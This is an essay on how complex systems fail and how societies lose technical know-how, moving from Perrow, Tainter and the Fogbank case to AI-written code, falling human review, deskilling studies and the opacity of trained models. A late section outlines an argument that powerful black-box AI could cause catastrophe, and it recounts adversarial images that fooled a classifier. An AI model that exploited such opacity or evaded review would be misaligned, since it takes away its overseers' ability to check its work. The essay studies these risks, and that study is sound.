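If a system has the same chance *p* of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in *t* years is

P(at least one accident) = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If the annual probability of an accident, *p*, is above zero, the chance of at least one accident approaches certainty as the system keeps running. At one in a thousand per year, an accident becomes more likely than not after about 700 years. At one in a million, it takes about 700,000 years. Perrow could call an accident inevitable in both cases, but society might reasonably accept the second system and reject the first. The size of *p* is therefore the important question, and it can't be determined from the theory.

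These objections don't refute Perrow's more modest claim that complexity makes some failures harder to foresee. The crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is an example. The spacecraft's legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signals as a sign that the spacecraft had landed and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. Leveson and colleagues stress that the legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified. Nobody had considered how they would interact. The crash also doesn't fit Perrow's definition of a system accident, which requires something to fail.

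The danger of such surprises depends on the system's design and the hazard it contains. Mars Polar Lander had no crew, so its loss killed nobody, but the same kind of mistake in an airliner could kill everyone on board.

It is also unclear how far the theory applies to the world as a whole. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off a worldwide chain of failures. Programmers fixed many of them in advance, and the failures that did occur stayed isolated. Perrow found this reassuring and concluded that his theory fits single systems, such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. They may be more tightly coupled now. When CrowdStrike distributed its faulty update in 2024, hospitals and airlines with no direct connection to each other lost the use of their computers on the same day.

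## Can a society forget how to repair the technology it depends on?

CrowdStrike's engineers found the cause of that failure quickly because they knew their own software. They would have needed much longer if everyone who understood it had retired ten years earlier. Other organisations have been in that position, including the one that maintains the US nuclear arsenal.

### Three kinds of loss

A bakery can lose the ability to make its best loaf in three ways. Someone can throw out the recipe, which is written knowledge. The only baker who can tell by feel when the dough is ready, which is a tacit skill, can retire. Or the mill that grinds the flour can close, making both the recipe and the skill useless.

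Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which few cyclists could explain and nobody teaches from a list of instructions. Written knowledge is easy to preserve by copying, but a tacit skill survives only if people keep practising it. They can stop practising while the technology is still in daily use, for example if they hand the work to AI systems.

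### Tainter's curve

A society may also lose capabilities because it no longer has the resources to maintain them. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, laws, specialists and infrastructure, all of which need continual upkeep.

Tainter's argument rests on a curve that plots the total benefit a society gets from complexity against how complex it is. The curve climbs steeply at first because people tend to try the cheapest and most effective solutions early. It flattens when each new fort or tax office still costs a lot but adds little, which leaves the society with few reserves for a drought or an invasion. Eventually the curve peaks and turns down, and beyond that point people would be better off with less complexity. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and substantial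 loss of complexity, and he thinks it can be a sensible way to save resources for many of those who live through it.

His best-known case is the western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself while Rome had rich neighbours to plunder, but once expansion stopped, the empire had to pay for the defence of a long frontier from its yearly harvests. Emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins, which went from almost pure silver under Augustus to a few percent by about 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to fund them. Some farmers abandoned their land, and by the fifth century many subjects saw little reason to defend the empire.

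One objection to Tainter's theory is that the eastern half of the Roman empire had much the same institutions and lasted for another thousand years. Historians such as Peter Heather put more weight on outside enemies, who seized rich provinces and their tax revenue. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has a good measure of a society's complexity or of the return on it, so after any collapse someone can say that the returns must have been low. New technology or a new source of energy can raise the return on complexity, as Tainter accepts, so a society that gains little from added complexity isn't bound to collapse.

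Tainter's theory is about cost, but it suggests that a society can start to forget a skill when its specialists lose their customers. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins points out that people in Britain stopped making pottery on the wheel after Roman rule ended there. A potter's wheel is a simple machine, and plenty of people must have remembered it for a while, but a potter who can't sell enough pots to live on won't train an apprentice.

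### Henrich's model

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that a population can lose a skill simply by becoming too small. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or insight. A larger population has more chances to produce one of these few, whom the next generation will then copy. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

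change in average skill = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the attempts vary. Skill holds steady when

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill needs about 230 learners to survive if α is six times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β. A population that shrinks from 5,000 to 500 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even though every learner is as able as before. These ratios are illustrations, since nobody has measured α and β for a real craft.

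Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older sites there, but hardly any from the last few thousand years. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Henrich argued that isolation had left them with too few people to learn from.

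Krist Vaesen and three colleagues challenged this line of research in 2016. They argued that the models depend on doubtful assumptions about how people learn, because children in many small societies learn mostly from their parents, who are rarely the best toolmakers. They also argued that the evidence doesn't show a consistent link between population size and the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools. Henrich and several colleagues replied that the effect doesn't require everyone to copy the best toolmakers. Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians gave up fishing because other food yielded more for the effort. If so, they chose to stop, and the model isn't needed to explain it.

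The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to be strong evidence. But the model has a useful implication for modern technology, that keeping a skill depends on how many people are learning it. A country of 300 million people can have a specialism with only fifty practitioners.

### The bomb designers

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. Designers they interviewed (also quoted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*) put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still needed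 judgement to decide which predictions to trust. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

The laboratories tried to preserve their knowledge anyway. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described a secret archive of weapons know-how, which scientists started because they feared that their skills were fading. Ten years later, the head of the agency in charge of the arsenal said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes both its archives and a new way of teaching weapons work, which at least addresses the problem that the textbook couldn't solve.

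MacKenzie and Spinardi's main historical evidence is the first Soviet atomic bomb. A spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, and had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

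These comparisons exaggerate the role of tacit skill. Even with perfect instructions, the Soviet Union would still have had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war. MacKenzie acknowledges that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of the theory. The designers also had reason to stress their own judgement, because a test ban threatened their work. MacKenzie adds that reinvention would be easier than invention, because people would know the task was possible, could draw on related industries such as nuclear power, and might settle for something much simpler.

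### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead for US Navy submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, started a programme to extend the warhead's life and needed to make more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, describes all three kinds of loss. NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant was left standing.

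NNSA knew this was one of the biggest risks to the programme, and it had a sensible plan. It would build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant to learn in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case Fogbank proved too hard to make. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. The pilot plant lost its funding for a while to other weapons programmes. NNSA dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

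In March 2007 NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises Los Alamos's 2009 explanation. Staff had reconstructed the process from old records, but the new factory made a purer material than the old one had, and the warhead needed one of the missing impurities. Written records can easily omit such a detail, because people have little reason to record an impurity that has never caused trouble. Engineers changed the process to restore the impurity.

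The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late and eight years after the decision to resume production. Relearning how to make Fogbank took less time, since NNSA was producing good Fogbank about two years after the factory opened. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to revive the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited. That is about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the whole programme to cost. GAO's breakdown doesn't list the new factory, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* prices at $50 million.

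The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a statement in which NNSA denied ever losing the recipe but admitted that retirements had made the work harder. The agency also described the new material as at least as good as the old. The denial may be true of the written recipe, but NNSA followed the records it had and got material it couldn't use, so it had plainly lost some of the knowledge it needed.

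Poor management explains much of the delay. GAO notes that the factory's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, from a group critical of the weapons laboratories, adds that officials had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, when they only needed to give its production some priority. But even a better-managed NNSA would have had to spend years relearning what its predecessors did routinely.

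### Does software speed up forgetting?

The game developer Jonathan Blow thinks something similar is happening to all software. In a 2019 talk, published as *Transcript of Preventing the collapse of civilization* (2021), he accepts that abstraction layers save work and that nobody should want to write everything in the processor's own instructions. But he argues that programmers who never work at the lower levels lose the ability to do so. Nanoglyph's *Preventing the Collapse of Civilization* (2019), a newsletter by a sympathetic engineer, sums up the talk as an attack on the assumption that abstraction has no drawbacks.

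Blow describes three ways complexity could speed up the loss. First, as systems grow, each person knows a smaller share of the whole and has less to pass on. Second, programmers spend their time on trivia that is out of date within months, such as which box to tick to make an image display properly in a game engine, when they could be learning how a processor's memory works. Third, as fewer people understand a hard subject, a beginner who searches for help is more likely to find a wrong answer. In Henrich's terms, complexity makes a skill harder to copy and leaves fewer people learning it.

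This mechanism is plausible, but Blow's evidence is mostly about software bugs and programmer productivity. He recorded every bug he met for a few days and spent several minutes of the talk going through them. He has no similar list from 1990, when he would also have used far less software. He argues that programmers have become unproductive by comparing the few visible changes to Facebook or Twitter each year with the thousands of engineers who work there. That ignores work that users don't see, such as keeping the service running for an enormous number of people. He contrasts these engineers with Ken Thompson, who wrote the first version of Unix in three weeks, but few programmers in any decade could have done that.

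Companies may also ship buggy software because customers put up with it. Blow replies that there is no reason to believe the industry can still produce robust software when it hasn't done so for decades. That is a fair challenge, but the decades without robust software could mean either that the industry has forgotten how to make it or that nobody has ever paid it to try.

Blow's best evidence that one generation can fail to pass its knowledge to the next is about hardware. The chip designer Bob Colwell once visited Texas Instruments to complain that many of its chips didn't work reliably. The staff agreed, and told him about faults he had missed. One of them blamed designers straight out of school, who hadn't known to ask how a change in packaging would affect the electricity inside. This is one man's recollection, but it describes the loss Blow worries about. It also shows that the knowledge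 still existed, since somebody at the company could explain the mistake.

The claim that such forgetting could end in collapse rests on analogy. Blow's main example is the end of the Bronze Age around the eastern Mediterranean, when a network of trading societies fell apart within about a century. He says that none of them survived, but Egypt did, in a weaker form. Bronze required copper and tin from places far apart, so a war that stopped the ships could stop production even if every smith remembered the craft. Such a loss of suppliers is weak evidence about whether programmers are forgetting how memory works.

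### What makes recovery likely?

Several of Blow's own examples ended in recovery. The Lycurgus cup, a Roman glass that looks green or red depending on where the light comes from, puzzled people until researchers found tiny particles of silver and gold in it. Other researchers used scans to work out the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator that had corroded into lumps on the seabed. Both groups had a surviving example and instruments that other industries had developed. People can also replace a lost technology without a surviving example. Nobody knows the recipe for the liquid fire that Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies, but modern armies built flamethrowers without it. The United States lost the ability to launch astronauts when it retired the space shuttle, and regained it in 2020 with a rocket from a company that hadn't existed when the shuttle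 first flew.

Replacement is often easier than reconstruction because engineers only have to match what the old technology did for its users. Replacement becomes hard when other parts depend on behaviour that nobody recorded, as the warhead depended on Fogbank's impurity. The Navy wanted the original material because it had worked in nuclear tests, and in 2000 nobody could show with computer models that a substitute would work the same way. By 2007 the models had improved enough for NNSA to try again.

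These successes are a biased sample, because researchers can study only the lost techniques that left some trace, and many may have left none. Recovery can also come far too late to help. The Lycurgus cup was explained roughly 1,600 years after it was made, which did no harm because no essential service depended on it. NNSA could wait an extra year because the old warheads were still in service and the Navy could replace their ageing parts, but engineers trying to restart a city's water treatment would have only days.

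Recovery also takes people who are free to learn, and usually more of them than planners expect. The first plan for Los Alamos called for 43 staff, and less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000. The leader of the Soviet bomb project asked for 70 people for its design centre, had to explain why he wanted so many, and eventually needed many times that number. These projects could recruit so many people because the rest of the economy fed, housed and equipped them.

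NNSA likewise had help from the other weapons laboratories and from private companies. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that to make disarmament as hard to reverse as possible, a country has to dismantle the whole network of materials, skills and institutions behind its weapons. By the same reasoning, a society can usually recover one lost technology while the industries around it still work. Recovery would be much harder if those industries all failed together, as they might in a global collapse, because the people who could relearn the old skills would be busy finding food.

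## What happens to human understanding when AI writes the software?

The people who first made Fogbank knew how to make it, even if their successors had to relearn the process. When AI writes a program, perhaps nobody has ever understood it. In 2026 several well-known programmers disagreed about how much this matters, and Lorin Hochstein, a former Netflix engineer, collected their posts in *Nobody knows how the whole system works*.

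According to Hochstein, Simon Wardley argued that it is dangerous to build things without understanding how they work underneath. Adam Jacob, who co-founded the software company Chef, replied that AI is changing how people develop software and is too useful to go away. Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, pointed out that programmers already had badly mistaken ideas about the processors and operating systems they use. Hochstein thought all three were right and added that the benefits exceed the risks, though one reader questioned how he could know that.

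Perens doesn't really answer Wardley, because a programmer who is wrong about processors can still rely on the people who design them. In a comment on the post, Wardley says that developers have always delegated work to libraries and compilers, but that with AI they also delegate understanding. He thinks that when an AI system explains its code, it only produces something that sounds plausible. Another reader, who is less worried, compares relying on AI's code to using any other product, and suggests that if the code needs to change, more AI can produce another version that is good enough.

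The disagreement is about whether a person must understand each layer or whether it is enough that an AI system can keep changing it.

### Programming as theory building

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) makes the classic argument for needing a person who understands the program. It claims that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, which Naur called their theory of the program, and that the code and documentation are secondary.

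His main example involves two groups of programmers. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored features the compiler already had, even though the documents covered them at length. Each time, group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested a simple solution that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

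Naur thought that a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how it corresponds to the world, justify why each part is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a change, none of which the documents make possible. For example, a payroll program might send payments on the 25th because the bank used to need three days to process them. Someone who knows this can safely change the date when the bank gets faster, but the code contains only the number 25 and not the reason for it.

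Naur called a program dead once its team had broken up. He considered it "strictly impossible" to revive such a program from its documentation alone, and advised new teams to throw the old code away and start again. A program that an AI system wrote and nobody studied would never have been alive in his sense, because no team would ever have understood it.

Naur's evidence is thin, since he describes only two cases, and "strictly impossible" is probably too strong. His deeper argument is that the theory depends on recognising similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, as in recognising faces. Computers have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Naur may be right that programmers can't fully write down what they know, but it doesn't follow that only humans can know it. An AI system that could reliably explain, justify and modify a program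 would pass most of his test, but the program's owners would still have nobody to turn to if the system were wrong or unavailable.

### Cognitive debt

Programmers have recently started to call this loss of understanding "cognitive debt". The older term "technical debt" refers to shortcuts in code that make it harder to change later. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, explains that cognitive debt is in developers' minds. Even if an AI system writes clear code, the people responsible for it may not know what it is supposed to do or how to change it.

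She saw this in a course where student teams built software products. By the seventh or eighth week, one team couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. Her account doesn't mention AI, and teams could get into this situation without it. AI may make it more common, because a team can now produce code much faster than its members can understand it.

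Haldar objects that the word "debt" makes the practice sound worse than it is. People take out mortgages to live in a house decades before they could pay for it in cash, and a new company may sensibly ship code it barely understands to find out whether anyone wants the product. This argument is good for a company that can throw the code away, but much weaker for a hospital that will run the same code for twenty years. The company that takes on the debt also may not be the one harmed, since much of the harm from a failure falls on its customers.

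### Is AI like a compiler?

Hardly anyone reads the instructions that a compiler produces. Programmers can trust a compiler because the rules of the language specify what each line of code will do. Requests to an AI system have no such rules, so it is consistent to insist that people read the code it writes.

A request in English leaves far more undecided. Suppose someone asks an AI coding agent, a system that can write and run code by itself, for a program that divides a £10 bill among three people. One version charges each person £3.33 and loses a penny. Another charges one person £3.34 and the other two £3.33. Both are reasonable, but an accounting program that needs the shares to add up to £10 will work only with the second. If the owner deletes the code and asks for it again, the agent may write the first version instead.

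Libraries and compilers also have many users. If a popular compiler has a bug, thousands of people may run into it, and one of them may report it to someone who can fix it. An agent usually writes code for a single project, so nobody outside that project is testing it.

These differences are a matter of degree, and agents are most like compilers where someone can write down everything that matters. The owner of the bill program, for example, could add a test that the shares must always sum to the total, and then any version that passed would be acceptable. Haldar thinks people can already keep the specification and regenerate the code when they need it for some kinds of application, but that in most cases they can't yet trust agents as they trust compilers.

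### How much code do people still review?

Programmers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can review before merging it into the main code. A second person would normally learn how the new code works during this review.

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed it. Companies' own figures are hard to compare, because one company may count every accepted autocomplete suggestion while another counts only whole changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in pull requests at 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period, 17 percent had them, which is a minimum because people can use AI without leaving a trace.

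The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

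The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that AI had raised output by about half. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12 percent in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

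Review didn't keep up:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so on these figures the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The number with a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds, so people at the company were reviewing more code than before, but a much smaller share of what they shipped. Pull requests attributed to AI were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, so colleagues don't seem to have been more willing to let AI's work through unreviewed.

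He and his colleagues consider the company unusually favourable for AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools, so the gain in output is probably larger than average. Reviews have become less thorough elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in its sample of open-source projects, most pull requests that people had written with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people without ownership of the code, which usually means having written a good part of it.

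### Has the software got worse?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if less review were letting many more faults through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the researchers describe as essentially stable. Within two weeks of merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

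This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out a growing number of latent faults. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, and people who review less may notice less. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's software was present for about five months before it crashed anything, and Log4Shell was present for eight years. A check of the first two weeks would have missed both. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a developer describes a problem that was harder to see because AI had produced so much code, and says that without AI "maybe we would have noticed earlier".

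He and colleagues had no data on outages. A list of outages traced to AI-written changes would not show whether AI code is riskier than human code. If AI writes 90 percent of a company's changes, about 90 percent of the outages caused by changes will involve AI even if its code is as safe as human code. Investigators would need to compare outages per change for AI and human changes of similar size and difficulty. They would also need to know who wrote what, which is unclear when a developer edits an agent's code before merging it. And if AI doubles the number of changes, outages could double even if each change is no riskier than before.

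### Do people learn less?

A team can recover from cognitive debt if its members are still good at working out what unfamiliar code does. In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI affects how people acquire this skill. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Each had 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. All the engineers then took a quiz without AI.

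The group with AI scored 50 percent on average, and the group without it scored 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when they review AI's work. AI saved only about two minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance.

How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. Four participants let AI do everything, finished fastest and scored 39 percent. Seven asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took two or three minutes longer and scored 65 percent, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may just have been more eager to learn.

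Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this result. But the engineers took the quiz minutes after the task, so it can't show what they would know after a year of using Trio at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody has a good answer to the larger question. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. AI companies have records of how huge numbers of people work, but those records don't measure what the users learn.

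Experienced people might also lose skills they already have. A 2025 study followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. Scientific American reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies during the three months before they got an AI system that highlights suspicious areas. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without the system, a drop of about a fifth.

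The study compared 1,443 procedures before and after the change, and patients weren't randomly assigned to AI. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the other patients without losing any skill. Detection rates also fell more at centres where they had started high, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

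A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their work without it was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, it would matter most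 in the first days after an AI system failed, when people were still used to having it.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described a similar problem in industrial plants that mostly ran themselves while a human operator watched. As Haldar summarises it, automation takes over the easy, regular parts of the job and leaves the operator to handle rare emergencies without the daily practice that used to build the necessary skill. Haldar thinks coding agents put programmers in the same position, because the agents can do most of the work but still need supervision.

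Suppose a reviewer checks twenty changes a day. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one change out of ten, the reviewer sees two mistakes a day and stays alert. If another agent makes one in only one change out of 10,000, the reviewer sees a mistake about every two working years and may well approve it. The second agent is still much safer. Even if the reviewer missed all of its mistakes, one change in 10,000 would be faulty, compared with one in 100 if the reviewer caught nine-tenths of the first agent's mistakes. Bainbridge's argument is therefore consistent with automation making a system safer on average. But it implies that human review is less reliable than it seems when failures are rare, so a company shouldn't count on it to stop the worst ones.

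Training people to be sceptical of AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which faulty AI advice misled doctors who had been taught about AI's weaknesses.

### Can AI explain the code instead?

AI can also help people understand software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 percent of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. An agent can read a large program in minutes, trace where a number comes from, and answer questions at any hour, and unlike the veteran engineer George, it can help more than one team at a time.

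Agents can also test old code that nobody understands. They can run it on thousands of inputs, record the outputs, and check that a new version produces the same ones. This makes replacing such code much less risky. AI has found flaws that people missed for decades, which suggests that it can learn a lot from code alone. He et al. cite an experiment in which later developers found code written with AI's help no harder to maintain than other code, but they also cite a study which found that AI weakened developers' understanding. Many companies already run programs whose developers left long ago, so it would be a mistake to compare AI-written software with an ideal in which someone understands every line.

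But an agent can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. It could find every place where the payroll program uses the 25th and guess that the date has something to do with the bank, but the guess might be wrong. Developers can reduce this problem by recording the original request, the alternatives they rejected and the reasons for their choice. Storey recommends this, and also that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. The company in He and colleagues' study would have needed much more of its developers' time to follow the second recommendation, since almost a third of its pull requests had no human review.

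A model's explanation of code is less useful as a check if the same model wrote the code. A model that misinterpreted the request may repeat the error when it reviews the code or writes the tests, which would be a common-cause failure. A different model might catch the mistake, but models trained on similar data could make some of the same mistakes.

An AI system also has to be available when something breaks. Many companies reach their AI tools through the same kinds of cloud services that run their own software. If a large outage took down both, engineers would have to repair code they had never read, without the system they relied on to explain it.

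## Are trained AI models a new kind of opaque technology?

Engineers can read the code that an AI system writes, though they often don't. The model that wrote the code is harder to examine because it consists mostly of numbers that nobody chose.

### Training and design

A programmer who designs a taxi-fare calculator looks up the tariff, say £3 a mile, and writes it into the code. A developer who trains one supplies only a general form, fare = *w* × miles, some past journeys, and an objective, such as making the squared error small. A program then starts *w* at an arbitrary value and adjusts it again and again:

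new w = old w − step size × slope of the error

Suppose *w* starts at 1, the step size is 0.05, and the only past journey was 2 miles long and cost £6. The squared error is (6 − 2w)², which has a slope of −16 when *w* is 1, so *w* rises to 1.8. The next two steps take it to 2.28 and 2.57. It eventually settles at 3, so the calculator now works using a value that nobody wrote.

The meaning of *w* is clear here because it is the price per mile. A large language model, the kind of AI that answers questions and writes code, can have many billions of these numbers, called weights, and training changes them all together. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, contrast trained systems with older AI built from explicit facts and rules. People can generally explain the conclusions of a rule-based system because each symbol in it has a defined meaning. The weights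 in a trained system have no such definitions. They also depend partly on chance, since training programs often shuffle the data.

Some companies release their models' weights and the fairly short code that runs them, but the models remain opaque. The code mainly lists which multiplications to carry out, and nobody can find a flaw in a language model by reading its weights, the way a skilled reader could have found the flaw in Log4j by studying its source code.

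Training also doesn't guarantee correct results for cases outside the data. If every past journey was under ten miles, and the real tariff drops to £2 a mile after that, the trained calculator will overcharge for longer trips even though it meets the objective the developer set.

### The argument from black boxes

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, a page on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, turn this difference into an argument about existential risk:

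1. So far, people have mostly developed technology by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly modifying random ones until they behave as desired, so they don't understand the mechanisms that result.
3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
4. If such systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

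They also list two counterarguments. The first is that step 1 may be false, because drug developers seem to rely heavily on trial and error. The second is that the argument shows at most that the risk is unusually high, not how high it is. If a well-understood technology had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and a black box were ten times as dangerous, the black box's risk would still be only one in 100,000.

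The second counterargument seems right, so the argument can't establish a large risk by itself. Step 3 also needs to compare trained systems fairly with hand-written ones. Mars Polar Lander crashed even though engineers understood every part of it, and a trained system may do a job more safely than the best hand-written design. But without an explanation of how the system works, people lose a way to tell in advance where it will fail.

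### Is it like aspirin?

Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for about seventy years without knowing that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. The pharmacologist John Vane had shown this by 1971, so the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain exaggerates the gap when he writes in *Intellectual Debt* that aspirin dates from 1897 and that an explanation of how it works followed in 1995.

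They could do so fairly safely because experience partly made up for the lack of an explanation. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule every time, and most patients resemble earlier patients. But aspirin had been in use for eighty years before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. The danger was hard to notice because it appeared only in an unusual combination of circumstances.

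Aspirin is a precedent for using technology without understanding it, but it doesn't show that doing so is harmless. AI models also get less of the kind of testing that made aspirin acceptable. Companies replace them every few months, and users keep giving them new tasks, so one model's good record on last year's tasks is weaker evidence of how the next model will behave. But developers can run a model a million times in a simulation without hurting anyone, which no drug company can do with patients.

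### Intellectual debt

Zittrain calls the gap between having an answer and knowing why it works "intellectual debt". Society has this debt when nobody knows the explanation, whereas cognitive debt affects a team that doesn't understand its own program. He thinks intellectual debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown.

One danger is that people can't predict how an unexplained system will handle odd cases. Google's image classifier, Inception, was very accurate, but even its builders couldn't say how it recognised a particular picture. MIT students changed the pixels of a cat photo too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier labelled it guacamole. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle. Testing the classifier on ordinary photos of cats and turtles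 would not have revealed either problem.

Zittrain worries more about what happens when many such systems interact. His example is a book about fly genetics that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. Seller A's price was always 99.83 percent of seller B's, presumably to be the cheapest. Seller B's was 127.059 percent of seller A's, perhaps because B didn't own a copy and planned to buy A's if anyone ordered one. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

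0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At one round a day, a book that starts at $50 passes $1.7 million on the 44th day, roughly the price the biologist Michael Eisen found A charging. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they would have kept prices stable only if B's markup had been below about 0.17 percent.

Neither seller needed machine learning for this, so systems can surprise people even when each one is simple enough to explain. But Eisen worked out both rules from a few days of prices. If each price had come from a trained model that used hundreds of inputs, he might have noticed that the prices were absurd but been unable to explain why or tell which seller's pricing had to change.

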